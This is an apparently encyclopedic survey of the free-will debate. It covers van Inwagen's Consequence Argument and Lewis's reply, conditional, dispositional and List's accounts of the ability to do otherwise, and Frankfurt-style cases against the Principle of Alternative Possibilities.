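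The sailor example refutes that account of unavoidability, but the sailor isn't much like the judge. He would have gone west whatever he wanted, whereas the judge's hand would normally have gone up if he had decided to raise it. A compatibilist can therefore accept Fischer's criticism of Slote without agreeing that the judge's inaction was unavoidable. Fischer was not certain that the principle Slote attacked was valid. Van Inwagen also defended his reasoning against Slote in *Modal inference and the free-will problem* (1991). After Hausmann's proof, a follower of Slote would have to say that "untouchable" is not what people mean by "unavoidable".

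### Was the judge able to break a law?

If N means "untouchable", step 6 means that nobody is able to do anything such that, if they did it, L might have been false. Van Inwagen had defended the fixity of the laws with an example. Suppose nothing ever travels faster than light, but a physicist called Jones could build an accelerator that would make protons do so. He never builds it because it would cost too much. It would then be true that nothing travels faster than light, but this wouldn't be a *law*, because Jones could carry out an experiment that would prove it false. Van Inwagen argues that, in general, a statement is not a law if anyone is able to make it false, even just by raising a hand.

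David Lewis replied in 1981, in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?". According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Thinking about Free Will*, van Inwagen calls it "the finest essay that has ever been written in defense of compatibilism". Lewis separates two abilities that "able to make a law false" might describe:

- In the *weak* sense, a person can make a law false if she can perform some act that would happen only if the law were broken, whether or not her act did the breaking.
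- In the *strong* sense, she can make a law false only if the act would break the law itself or cause another event that broke it.

Jones has the strong ability, since his accelerator would cause the proton to exceed the speed of light. Lewis agrees that nobody can do that to a real law. But he thinks the judge needs only the weak ability. On Lewis's theory, if the judge had raised his hand, history would have been exactly as it was until shortly before his decision. Then something small would have happened that our laws rule out, perhaps the firing of an extra neuron, and he would have decided to show mercy. His raising his hand would not have broken any law, and it would not have caused the earlier event that did. (Nothing can be both a law and false, so the laws in that situation would have been slightly different from ours.)

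Lewis rejects either a premise or Beta, depending on which sense of "able" is meant, a point Šuster discusses in *Arguing about Free Will*. In the weak sense, the judge is able to make L false, so step 6 is wrong. In the strong sense, steps 4 and 6 are both true, but Beta fails to establish step 7, because the judge is able to make P false just by raising his hand.

In *Lewis on what we can do*, Pruss (2010) identifies an intuitive principle that Lewis has to deny: if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. The principle is too strong as stated. Ruth can stand up, and the moon would go on circling the earth if she did, but she can't make the moon do that. An incompatibilist would have to restrict the principle to things that would not have happened anyway. A compatibilist who follows Lewis will reject the restricted principle too, because it would turn the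 judge's ordinary ability to raise his hand into an ability to make a law of nature false.

Van Inwagen's main answer is that Lewis's distinction doesn't make the weak ability believable. In *Ginet's Principle* (2025), he imagines that at five o'clock the past and the laws already determine that Tim will drink a third martini at 7:07. Sophie, a soft determinist, tells Tim the next day that he was able to stop at two. But Tim would have stopped at two only if something had happened between five and 7:07 that was causally impossible, given how things stood at five. Van Inwagen says Sophie therefore credits Tim with the power to work miracles. It doesn't help her to point out that no law forbids stopping at two martinis, because no law forbids being in Jerusalem thirty seconds from now either, and someone far away would still need a miracle to get there in time.

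Van Inwagen adds a case in which you are a soft determinist who has come to believe that you will answer "Yes" to an important question next week. A friend begs you to promise to say "No". You refuse, because you won't say "No" unless something causally impossible happens. Your friend replies that, by your own philosophy, this doesn't show that you are unable to say "No". Van Inwagen asks how you could then explain your refusal, and he isn't sure of the best answer.

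There seems to be a simple explanation. To promise sincerely, you must believe that you will keep the promise, not just that you can. A libertarian who learned from a reliable time traveler that she would freely say "Yes" couldn't sincerely promise to say "No" either. The case therefore shows little about determinism.

The martini example is more effective, though van Inwagen gives compatibilists a decent response to it. Suppose the past and the laws determine that a window will never break. It would still break if a brick hit it, and in that case the past and the laws would not have determined that it would never break. Like the window's fragility, Tim's ability to stop at two could be real even though he is certain not to exercise it, so nobody would ever see him work a miracle.

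In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee sides with Lewis about what freedom requires but finds a problem in his view of laws. Lewis held the Humean view, on which laws only summarize what happens. Beebee thinks that, on this view, he can't rule out that people are able to perform miracles. She responds by explaining abilities in terms of what people would do under certain conditions. Her defense of Lewis therefore depends on a positive account of ability, of a kind that incompatibilists tend to reject.

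### Could the past have been different?

A compatibilist who wants to avoid small miracles can keep the laws fixed and reject step 4 instead. If the judge had raised his hand under the same laws, every earlier state of the world, as far back as the Big Bang, would have been at least slightly different. Lampert and Waldrop list John Turk Saunders, John Perry and Cian Dorr among the philosophers who have challenged the fixity of the past. Dorr's 2016 paper, "Against Counterfactual Miracles", argues that we should keep the laws fixed when we consider what would have happened if things had gone differently.

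This reply needs a distinction parallel to Lewis's. The judge was able to do something such that, if he had done it, the distant past would have been different. He was not able to *cause* the distant past to be different. Something similar seems true in more ordinary cases. Suppose a scrupulous witness signs only statements she knows to be true, and she declines to sign one saying that the car was red. She is able to sign it, and there is a natural sense in which, if she had signed, the car would have been red. But she has no power over the color of the car. (Lewis would prefer to say that, if she had signed, the car would still have been blue and she would have signed something false.)

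Van Inwagen defends the fixed past with the statement "The Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588, and Peter van Inwagen never visits Alaska". If this is true, he could make it false only by going to Alaska, because he can do nothing about the Armada. But the Armada is a convenient choice, since his going to Alaska wouldn't require the battle to have ended differently. If determinism is true and he never goes, however, a *complete* description of the world in 1588, together with the laws of nature, entails that he never goes.

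Van Inwagen's recent defense is more direct. Ginet wrote that "our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past", and van Inwagen tries to show how strange it would be if that were false. He calls the actual past, in every detail, "Clio". He argues that anyone who denies that the past is fixed in the way Ginet meant must accept that she is able to do something such that, if she did it, she might be in a position to say truly, "Clio is not part of the actual past." Van Inwagen thinks no one could have such an ability, though he doesn't accuse those who disagree of denying the obvious.

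One could also make the fixed past true by definition. According to *van Inwagen on Free Will*, van Inwagen did something like this in his 1983 book when he defined the ability to make a statement false. In his example, we suppose that Nostradamus predicted that the Sphinx would last until the end of the world. If President Nasser of Egypt could have had the Sphinx destroyed, he could have made it false that all of Nostradamus's predictions were correct. But that follows only if we hold the past constant, since otherwise Nostradamus might have predicted something else. So van Inwagen built a fixed past into his definition. This gives the right answer about Nasser, but it can't refute anyone who rejects step 4. They only have to state their disagreement in other words, or explain why the laws are not fixed in the sense the definition creates.

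In her entry, Vihvelin points out that the same oddness arises outside debates about free will. Suppose determinism is true and nobody strikes a certain match. If someone had struck it, either the laws or the past would have been different. Everyone needs a theory of such statements, whatever they think about free will, and that theory has to specify which would have been different. Incompatibilists can accept this, and agree that the past or the laws would have been different if the judge had raised his hand, without accepting the compatibilist's conclusion that he was *able* to raise it.

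Van Inwagen's 2025 paper reduces the disagreement to two principles. Say that a possible world is *open* to someone if they are able to do something such that, if they did it, that world might be the actual one. (His own term is "might-world".) The argument then runs:

1. Every world that is open to anyone has the same laws as our world.
2. Every world that is open to anyone is in the same state as our world at some time.
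3. If determinism is true, no other world has both the same laws as ours and a state in common with it.
4. So if determinism is true, the only world open to anyone is the actual one.

Step 3 is a definition of determinism, so the argument depends on the first two steps. Lewis denies the first, and Dorr's view of counterfactuals gives a compatibilist reason to deny the second. Van Inwagen defends only the second in this paper. He says that both must be *necessary* truths for the argument to show that determinism and free will conflict in every possible world, and he argues that each is necessarily true if true.

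He doesn't expect to convert anyone who rejects them, and says he is assessing the drawbacks of compatibilism. Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, agree that denying the fixity of either the past or the laws has a theoretical drawback, and they criticize several recent attempts to avoid it.

The Consequence Argument was appealing at first because nobody seemed able to deny its premises. Everyone still accepts that we can't cause the past or the laws of nature to be different, but this is too weak to show that determinism removes the ability to do otherwise. The stronger premise, that we can do only what would leave both the past and the laws as they are, does support that conclusion. In a deterministic world, though, only what people actually do meets that condition, so a compatibilist has no reason to grant the premise. Incompatibilists can still say that the stronger premise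 is the simpler and more natural account of how the past and the laws limit us, and Vihvelin, herself a compatibilist, admits that they have a point.

### What a sound version would establish

If every step of the Consequence Argument is correct, determinism would mean that nobody is able to do anything other than what they do. The argument does not show that determinism is true, so libertarians and hard determinists can both accept it.

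The argument also does not apply to a deterministic world where people have always existed, because H describes a time before there were people. More seriously, van Inwagen's 1975 version covers only laws that are not about the voluntary behavior of rational agents. He allows that there might be psychological laws about what people choose to do, and that a determinism based on those laws might be compatible with free will.

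The Consequence Argument concerns only the ability to do otherwise. To conclude that the judge would not be responsible for the criminal's death in a deterministic world, an incompatibilist has to add the premise that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism describes how compatibilists disagree here. Some say that determinism leaves the ability to do otherwise intact, so they have to reject a step of the argument. Others can accept every step and deny that responsibility, or any kind of free will worth caring about, depends on that ability.

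## Compatibilist accounts of being able to do otherwise

Even if the Consequence Argument fails, that would not show that people in a deterministic world can do otherwise. Compatibilists who think people have this ability also need to explain what it is. Their explanations grew out of the simpler idea that freedom is doing what one wants.

### Hobbes and Hume

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that a free person finds "no stop" in doing what he has the will or desire to do. In 1748, David Hume defined liberty as the power to act or not act as one's will decides, and he thought everyone had it except prisoners in chains. On this view, a person whose actions have causes is still free unless something obstructs her. Suppose Ruth keeps quiet at a meeting because she wants to avoid a row, and nobody has gagged her. Determinism implies that her wish has causes, but not that anything obstructs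 her.

Doing what one wants is not always enough for freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism gives the example of a person with psychosis who acts exactly as she wants while hallucinating. Nothing obstructs her, but she hardly seems to act of her own free will. Doing what one wants also does not require being able to do otherwise. John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room, finds a friend there and gladly stays, unaware that he could not leave.

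### The conditional analysis

To cover alternatives, compatibilists from Hume to G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer in the twentieth century explained "could have" in terms of "would have, if". On this *conditional analysis*, "Ruth could have spoken" means:

If Ruth had chosen to speak, she would have spoken.

It seems true that Ruth would have spoken if she had chosen to, since her voice worked and she had the floor. The matching claim about Locke's man, that he would have left if he had chosen to, is false because the door was locked. The conditional about Ruth can also be true in a deterministic world. The past and the laws of nature may guarantee that she would not choose to speak, but they don't imply that she would have failed if she had chosen to.

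An incompatibilist will ask why it matters what Ruth would have done if she had made a choice that the past and the laws of nature ruled out. Classical compatibilists replied that the conditional separates what is within a person's control from what isn't. Ruth would have spoken if she had chosen to, but the plan's author would not have vanished if she had chosen that. This difference exists whether or not determinism is true.

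The conditional analysis also fails in an example from the Stanford entry. A girl called Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who doesn't know this, brings home a blond Labrador puppy and a black one and tells her to pick up whichever she likes. She happily picks up the black one. If she had wanted to pick up the blond puppy, she would have done so, because she would not then have had the condition. The analysis therefore implies that she was able to pick up the blond puppy, but she wasn't.

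Adding that Danielle must also have been able to *choose* the blond puppy makes the analysis circular, because it then uses "able" to explain "able". If this second "able" means "she would have chosen it if she had chosen to choose it", the same problem arises over whether she was able to choose to choose it.

In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, the philosopher Christian List (2011) adapts a more general argument from Keith Lehrer. It starts from two statements, that Danielle does not try to pick up the blond puppy and that if she does not try, she cannot pick it up. These imply that she cannot pick it up. But they seem consistent with "if she tried, she would succeed", so that conditional can't mean the same as "she can". This argument is less convincing than the puppy story, because a defender of the analysis will say that "cannot" in the second statement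 already denies the conditional, so the three statements only look consistent.

Most philosophers think the simple conditional analysis has been refuted, but some still work on improved versions. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) propose a version in which the past would have been different if the person had acted otherwise, and argue that it avoids the problems of some other conditional accounts.

### Abilities as dispositions

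Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, often called the *new dispositionalists*, kept the old idea but changed how to test for an ability. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions. A glass is fragile because of its structure, even if it is determined never to break, like the window discussed earlier. Vihvelin thinks an ability is a disposition or a bundle of dispositions.

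Here is roughly how one would find out whether Ruth was able to speak:

1. Identify the intrinsic features of Ruth that operate when she makes a choice and acts on it. Intrinsic features are those that an exact duplicate of her would share.
2. Keep those features fixed, and suppose that they operate unimpaired.
3. Vary the circumstances, including the reasons she has for speaking.
4. See whether she speaks in a suitably wide range of these cases.

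The chair might ask for her opinion directly, or the plan might threaten somebody's job. If Ruth speaks in enough of these cases, she was able to speak at the actual meeting. The past in these cases can differ from the actual past, just as we don't judge whether a glass is fragile only by what happens while it stays in its box. Vihvelin adds in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that people can examine their reasons critically and sometimes change them, so an adult's choices can vary in ways that a young child's can't.

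The test keeps Danielle's condition fixed. Even if her father offered her money to take the blond puppy, or told her that the black one belonged to someone else, she still wouldn't pick up the blond one, so she is unable to. The conditional analysis gave the wrong answer because imagining that she wanted the blond puppy meant imagining her without the condition.

This solution depends on what goes into step 1. Danielle's arms work normally, so she would pass if the test covered only the features she uses to carry out a choice. Fara's analysis concerns what people do when they *try*, but Danielle never gets as far as trying. A dispositionalist therefore needs an account of the ability to choose as well as the ability to act.

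### Which test cases count?

Critics object that the dispositionalists choose convenient test cases. Suppose a colleague has hidden a device in the meeting room that would paralyze Ruth at the first sign she was about to speak. She keeps quiet for her own reasons, so the device never operates. Frankfurt's 1969 thought experiment has this structure. Smith, Vihvelin and Fara would say Ruth was able to speak. Their tests exclude cases where the device operates, because it would interfere with the features being tested. But many people would say she couldn't have spoken with that device in the room.

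The Stanford entry on compatibilism leaves open whether dispositionalists are entitled to this restriction. Fischer ignores such devices in his own theory too, but he thinks this only helps to describe the control Ruth had over what she actually did, and doesn't give her an alternative.

Vihvelin's distinction between *narrow* and *wide* abilities helps here. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *Causes, Laws, and Free Will*, a person's narrow ability depends only on her intrinsic features, while her wide ability also depends on her surroundings. A cyclist can keep her narrow ability, the skill of riding a bike, while something around her takes away her wide ability. For Vihvelin, something is an obstacle only if the person would have failed had she tried with it present. Leaving out interference is reasonable when the question is about narrow abilities, but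 harder to defend when the question is whether Ruth could have spoken *there and then*.

List gives the example of a pianist who can normally play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. She has the general ability to play it well, but she can do little to play better that afternoon. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, calls the general kind of ability *global* and the kind the pianist lacks *local*. Whittle argues that dispositional accounts capture global abilities, whereas moral responsibility depends on local ones. *Abilities to do otherwise* contains a related objection to Vihvelin, that circumstances partly define an ability. Playing the sonata at home and playing it at an audition would then be different abilities.

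Whether Ruth seems able to speak depends on how much of her actual situation the test holds fixed. If it holds fixed her colleagues, her tiredness and her bad mood, she might still speak in some of the remaining cases. If it holds fixed everything down to the last particle in her brain, determinism leaves only the case where she stays silent. Incompatibilists think this second test is the right one. Dispositionalists can fairly reply that nobody tests any other ability that way. They still have to explain why the test should hold fixed Ruth's bad mood but not the exact state of her neurons, and appealing to "a suitably wide range" of cases doesn't explain it.

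### List's agential possibilities

List thinks that conditional and dispositional accounts make compatibilism too easy. In his view, Ruth was free only if speaking and keeping quiet were both really possible for her at the time. He argues that this too can be true under determinism.

Determinism implies that only one future is *physically* possible. Incompatibilists infer that only one course of action is possible *for the agent*, but List rejects this step. Physics describes the world in full detail, while theories of human action describe only people's states of mind, actions and visible surroundings. List calls this coarser description the *agential state*. He assumes that the agential state cannot differ unless the physical state differs too (*supervenience*), but that many physical states can produce the same agential state (*multiple realizability*).

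A small numerical example shows how this works. A toy world lasts for three ticks, and a number from 1 to 12 gives its complete physical state at each tick. It starts in state 1, 2, 3 or 4, and its only law is "add 4". Ruth's agential state depends on the number as follows:

- From 1 to 4, she is listening.
- From 5 to 8, she is weighing whether to speak.
- From 9 to 11, she is keeping quiet.
- At 12, she is speaking.

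The law allows four histories:

| Physical history | Ruth's history |
|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9 | Listens, weighs, keeps quiet |
| 2, 6, 10 | Listens, weighs, keeps quiet |
| 3, 7, 11 | Listens, weighs, keeps quiet |
| 4, 8, 12 | Listens, weighs, speaks |

Anyone who knows the number at one tick can work out all the others, so the physical world is deterministic. But Ruth's state at the second tick is the same in all four histories, and it can lead to either silence or speech. If the four starting states are equally likely, someone who knows only that Ruth is weighing whether to speak should give speech a probability of 1/4, while someone who knows that the number is 8 should give it a probability of 1.

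List states this precisely. Let *h* be a history and *h*ₜ the part of it up to time *t*. A level of description is deterministic if, for any two possible histories *h* and *h′* at that level:

if *h*ₜ = *h′*ₜ, then *h* = *h′*

In the toy world, this holds for the physical histories but not for Ruth's, because her two histories match up to the second tick and then diverge. An action is *agentially possible* at a time if it happens in some agential history that matches the actual one up to that time, so speaking and keeping quiet are both agentially possible for Ruth at the second tick.

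The mathematics correctly shows that a world can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another, but this alone does not establish that Ruth is able to do otherwise.

### Real openness or ignored detail?

Suppose the actual physical history is 2, 6, 10. Ruth speaks only in the history 4, 8, 12, so she could have spoken only in a world that was different from the start. The physical past and the laws settle every later physical state, and each physical state settles what the agent is doing, so Ruth's two apparent branches collapse into one. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, uses this kind of reasoning against List, and Sekatskaya and Gebharter (2024), in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, call it the *collapse argument*.

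Cyr and Gilley compare List's account to a video game in which the same scene can come from two different states of the code. To the player, either of two scenes could come next. But the code is already in one state or the other, and a player who discovered this would realize she had no real alternative. Cyr and Gilley conclude that openness at the coarse level reflects only a limit on what psychology can predict.

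List would say that this gets the relation between the levels wrong. His argument for treating agential possibilities as real has three parts:

- The best guide to what exists in any domain is the best scientific theory of that domain.
- Physics can't replace psychology, even though mental states depend on physical ones, so the things that psychology describes are real too.
- The best theories of human action assume that people have more than one option. Adding or removing an option that nobody chooses can even change what these theories predict.

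List thinks that anyone who says it is merely useful to talk as if people had options should, to be consistent, say the same about electrons and magnetic fields. He also appeals to Kratzer's theory of "can". On his reading, "Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar" means that Brutus could have done so in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the complete physical history of the world.

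List is right that a coarse description can explain what people do better than a detailed one. Learning that the world was in state 6 would not help anyone understand why Ruth kept quiet. But theories of choice may need only a weaker sense of "could" than he thinks. An economist who says that a shopper could have bought pears may mean only that the shop had pears, the shopper could afford them, and she would have got them if she had chosen them. This is the conditional sense of "could", and in this sense the economist's claim would be true even if the shopper's state of mind guaranteed that she would buy apples.

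In response to a related worry, List replies that good theories of choice allow for weakness of will, so a person's beliefs and preferences don't settle what she will do. Today's theories may leave choices open in this way, but a more detailed theory might not. In the toy world, suppose psychologists learn to distinguish weighing calmly (states 5 to 7) from weighing angrily (state 8). Each kind of weighing now has only one possible successor, so by the time Ruth is weighing whether to speak, she no longer has alternatives, although nothing about her has changed.

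List accepts that if psychology turned out to be deterministic, people would not have free will in his sense. He thinks this is unlikely because genes, upbringing and social background explain only part of the variation in how people behave. That is weak evidence that people's choices are really open, since the same variation would remain unexplained if behaviour were determined by details researchers had missed.

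### Does the agent control which branch happens?

Even if the openness is real, it isn't enough for control. On a coarse description, a die in mid-air can land on any of its six faces, but the die doesn't control the result. Similarly, someone's agential state may leave it open that she wins the lottery, but she can't win at will. List recognizes this and considers a stricter definition, on which a person is able to do something only if it is agentially possible *and* she would succeed if she tried. This would restore the old conditional as an extra requirement.

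The Stanford entry on compatibilism raises the objection that agents have no power over the link between the levels. In the toy world, Ruth has no power over the starting state, the law, or the fact that state 10 is one in which she keeps quiet. Together these facts entail her silence. In *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, Birch (2020) turns this into a version of the Consequence Argument with an added premise, *Fixed Mapping*, that nobody can change which agential state goes with which physical state.

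List claimed that arguments of this kind make a category mistake by mixing levels. Birch replies that people mix levels all the time and still make sense, as when someone correctly says that she can't stop a virus from mutating. List himself mixes levels when he says that agential states depend on physical ones.

List can accept Fixed Mapping, which is hard to deny, and still say that Ruth was able to do something that would have required a different physical past. That is a familiar compatibilist reply to the Consequence Argument, so his theory doesn't avoid the older dispute. Birch also points out that List's definition of agential possibility keeps only the agential past fixed, which an incompatibilist would never accept. In Birch's view, the definition describes compatibilism without arguing for it. Sekatskaya and Gebharter suggest that List should say openly that the agential past is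 fixed and the physical past isn't, and accept that he is a classical compatibilist.

Alfred Mele has also raised a problem about luck against List. Ruth has the same thoughts, reasons and mood in states 6 and 8, but she goes on to keep quiet from state 6 and to speak from state 8. Nothing about her state of mind explains the difference, and she cannot control which physical state she is in.

List answers that what is possible for a person is different from what is rational for her. He gives the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly said "here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to take back his criticism of the Church. List thinks that Luther could have taken it back, even though he fully endorsed his refusal. Luther's refusal was not a matter of chance, because it was the only option that his beliefs and values supported, and taking the criticism back would have betrayed his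 convictions.

Sekatskaya and Gebharter think this solves only part of the problem. It gives Luther what they call *rational control*, because what he did makes sense given his earlier state of mind. It doesn't give him *causal control*, which would require something in him to make the difference between the two futures. In later work, List says that an intention controls an action if the person would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. Ruth's decision to keep quiet probably controls her silence in this sense, but that doesn't explain why her deliberation ended in that decision.

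The luck problem arises because List keeps the agent's whole state of mind fixed up to the moment of choice. The dispositional account avoids it, because in its test cases Ruth speaks when she has better reasons to. But those cases don't show that she could have spoken with exactly the reasons she had. This table sets out what each account considers when someone asks whether a person could have done otherwise:

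| Account | What stays the same | What is different | Could Danielle have picked up the blond puppy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional analysis | Her situation | Her choice | Yes, wrongly |
| Dispositional accounts | The intrinsic features she uses to choose and act | Her circumstances and reasons | No |
| List's account | Her state of mind and surroundings up to the choice | The physical details underneath | No, if psychology rules it out |

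### What these accounts require of an agent

None of these accounts requires the complete physical past and the laws of nature to leave more than one action open. They do require some or all of the following:

- **Success if she chooses.** The agent would have done the other thing if she had chosen to, and nothing in her surroundings would have stopped her. The conditional analysis requires only this.
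- **The capacity to choose it.** No condition like Danielle's prevents her from forming the choice. Dispositional accounts add this requirement.
- **Sensitivity to circumstances.** The features that produce her choices would lead her to do the other thing in a suitably wide range of cases. Dispositional accounts require this as well.
- **Openness at the level of agency.** Her state of mind and surroundings, up to the moment of choice, are consistent with more than one action. Only List requires this.
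- **Control by her intentions.** What she does depends on what she intends. List states this as a separate condition of free will, in addition to having alternatives.

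## Compatibilist accounts that do without alternatives

Many compatibilists have stopped arguing about whether people under determinism can do otherwise, because they think moral responsibility doesn't depend on it. They reject the *Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, or PAP:

People are morally responsible for something they did only if they could have done otherwise.

Before 1969 almost everyone in the debate accepted PAP, so compatibilists had to explain how people could have alternatives in a deterministic world. If PAP is false, they don't need to explain this.

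PAP seems plausible partly because "I had no choice" is such a common excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) also sets out an argument from the principle that "ought" implies "can". Suppose Kristin robs a bank:

1. If Kristin is blameworthy for robbing the bank, she ought not to have robbed it.
2. If she ought not to have robbed it, she could have refrained.
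3. So if she is blameworthy, she could have refrained.

This supports PAP for blame but not for praise. Someone who does a good deed has done what she ought to do, so it doesn't follow that she could have done anything else.

### Black and Jones

*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt 1969) begins with threats. Jones decides to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that, and he does it. If he forgot his earlier decision and acted from terror alone, he isn't responsible for the act. But suppose he acted only on his original reasons, even though the threat would have been enough to move him. Frankfurt thinks Jones is then as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, since a threat excuses people only when they act because of it.

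One could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changes the example. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather not intervene unless he has to, so he waits while Jones makes up his mind. If Jones were about to decide against the act, Black would make him decide to do it. He could use a potion, hypnosis or direct control of Jones's brain, whichever the reader thinks would remove Jones's alternatives. In a common retelling, the act is shooting Smith. Jones decides to shoot Smith for his own reasons and does so, and Black never has to intervene.

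Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, but he seems just as much to blame as if Black had not been involved. According to Frankfurt, this is because Black made the shooting unavoidable without helping to bring it about. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. Frankfurt argues that a fact that doesn't help explain an act can't excuse it. When we accept "I couldn't help it" as an excuse, we assume it explains why the speaker acted.

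Locke's man, who gladly stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked, is a weaker counterexample to PAP than Jones, because Black controls Jones's decision as well as his action. Locke's man couldn't have left, but he could have decided to leave and tried the door, and we might hold him responsible only for his decision.

Defenders of PAP usually allow the alternatives to come before the act. Tom turns violent when he drinks, and by the time he punches someone he may be unable to stop himself. He is still to blame if he could have stayed sober. A fair test of PAP therefore needs a case like Jones's, where the blame doesn't trace back to an earlier choice.

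### Flickers of freedom

Black acts only if he notices something, which suggests that Jones had an alternative after all. If what Black would notice is an inclination to spare Smith, then Jones could at least have had that inclination. Fischer calls such small alternatives "flickers of freedom". An inclination is hardly something a person does, so it seems a poor basis for blame. In 1984 Margery Naylor suggested a better candidate, that Jones could have avoided *shooting Smith on his own*, because if Black had stepped in, the shooting would have been Black's work.

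Fischer replies that this alternative isn't *robust* enough to matter. If Black had stepped in, Jones wouldn't have chosen anything. It is hard to see how the possibility of being controlled by Black could make Jones responsible for what he did on his own.

Some defenders of PAP answer that Jones would at least have refrained from making the decision he actually made, and that refraining is a kind of doing. This stretches the word "refraining", because a man knocked unconscious also fails to decide to shoot, but nobody would say he refrained. Others say the alternative matters only as a sign that nothing determined Jones's decision. This is more reasonable, but it makes the absence of determinism the real requirement for responsibility, and the alternative only evidence that this requirement is met.

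### The warning sign

Black also needs a way to know what Jones is about to decide. In a footnote, Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet developed an objection to this part of the story. Suppose Jones's face twitches, Black sees that he needn't intervene, and Jones decides to shoot.

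- If the twitch, or whatever causes it, determines the decision, then a libertarian will deny that Jones is responsible. The example would assume that responsibility is compatible with determinism.
- If it doesn't determine the decision, then Jones could have decided to spare Smith even after the twitch, and Black would have been too late to stop him. Jones would then have had a real alternative.

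In neither case does the example give a libertarian someone she should regard as both responsible and without alternatives.

Fischer replies by accepting determinism in the example. Whether or not Jones is responsible, Black doesn't affect his responsibility, because Black never interferes. So if Jones is excused, it isn't because Black leaves him without alternatives. This reply keeps Frankfurt's main idea but no longer provides a clear counterexample to PAP.

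Other philosophers have looked for a case without a determining sign. In *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998), Alfred Mele and David Robb designed one to escape Widerker's and Kane's objections. With Jones and Smith in the leading roles, it runs roughly like this:

1. Black starts a process in Jones's brain that neither monitors nor affects his deliberation.
2. At noon, the process will make Jones decide to shoot Smith, unless he decides to do so on his own at that very moment.
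3. Jones's deliberation is indeterministic, in whatever way libertarians require.
4. At noon he decides on his own to shoot, so Black's process does not produce the decision.

The dilemma depends on a sign of what Jones will decide, and this case has none. But Black's process has to block every brain event that would have amounted to a different decision. The state of Jones's brain before noon then seems to guarantee that he will decide to shoot, leaving open only whether his own deliberation or Black's process produces the decision. A libertarian may reply that she would not hold Jones responsible for a decision whose content was already settled. Mele and Robb can answer that what settled the content had no influence on how Jones reached the decision.

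In Pereboom's case, Joe is thinking about claiming an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a moral reason first struck him with a certain force, and even then he might go ahead. Nothing determines whether such a reason will occur to him. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make him choose to cheat if it detected a moral reason of that force. No such reason occurs to him, so the device never intervenes, and he chooses to cheat.

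The device responds only to something that never happens, so no actual sign determines Joe's choice. A moral reason might have occurred to him at any moment before he chose, but that would have triggered the device without letting him choose to be honest. Joe therefore seems to be to blame without having had a robust alternative. A defender of PAP can still reply that Joe is to blame for choosing to cheat because he could and should have thought harder about whether it was moral. This reply works only if thinking harder was up to Joe, so Pereboom's case is strongest if Joe has no control over whether moral reasons occur to him.

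### A power that nobody uses

Vihvelin rejects Frankfurt's argument for a different reason. Although she is a compatibilist, she holds in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that anyone persuaded by his stories has fallen for a bad argument. Black has the power to take away Jones's ability to decide otherwise, but she argues that Jones keeps that ability because Black never uses his power. Similarly, Ruth can still drive home if a thief could have stolen her car keys but didn't.

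The harder case is a thief who would certainly steal the keys if Ruth were about to leave. Even if the thief never moves, one may doubt that she can drive home. Likewise, the man in Locke's locked room can't leave, even if he never tries the door. Vihvelin's test for an obstacle is whether an attempt would fail, and it distinguishes the lock from Black. The lock would defeat an attempt to leave, whereas Black would act before Jones made any attempt. That difference is real, but it seems odd that Jones should be freer because Black would intervene earlier.

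She and Frankfurt both hold Jones responsible, and neither thinks determinism is needed to excuse or condemn him. They disagree about whether to say he could have done otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is little consensus in the literature on PAP. Frankfurt's general point is more persuasive than any one example. Even someone who thinks every example fails has to explain why an idle device should affect how much blame Jones deserves.

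### What follows if PAP is false

Rejecting PAP doesn't establish that responsibility is compatible with determinism. Black plays no part in what Jones does, but if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature determine every detail of how Jones decides. Fischer made this point in *Responsibility and Control* (1982), arguing that an incompatibilist can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility doesn't require alternatives.

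Frankfurt would replace PAP with a principle that excuses a person only if he acted *solely* because he could not have done otherwise. Someone who also acted because he really wanted to may be responsible, even if he was bound to do it. Frankfurt rejects the weaker principle that a person isn't responsible if he acted *because* he could not have done otherwise. Incompatibilists could use that principle just as well as PAP, since they think determined agents act because of causes that leave them no alternative.

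Van Inwagen's *Direct Argument* against this view doesn't use PAP. Nobody is responsible for the distant past or the laws of nature. If a person isn't responsible for something, van Inwagen argues, she isn't responsible for its inevitable consequences either. Under determinism, those consequences include everything she does. A compatibilist who rejects PAP therefore needs to explain what makes people responsible for inevitable acts. Frankfurt's appeal to what a person "really wanted to do" is the beginning of such an explanation.

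### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

In 1971 Frankfurt tried to explain what it is for a person to really want what moves her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism describes his theory. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as eat cheesecake. A person's *will* is the first-order desire that actually moves her to act. A *second-order desire* is a desire about desires, such as wishing one wanted to exercise.

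Some second-order desires concern only what it is like to have a desire. A psychotherapist might wish to feel a craving for narcotics in order to understand a patient, without wanting the craving to make her take any. If she did want a desire to move her to act, she would have what Frankfurt calls a *second-order volition*. On his theory, people act of their own free will when their action comes from the will they want to have.

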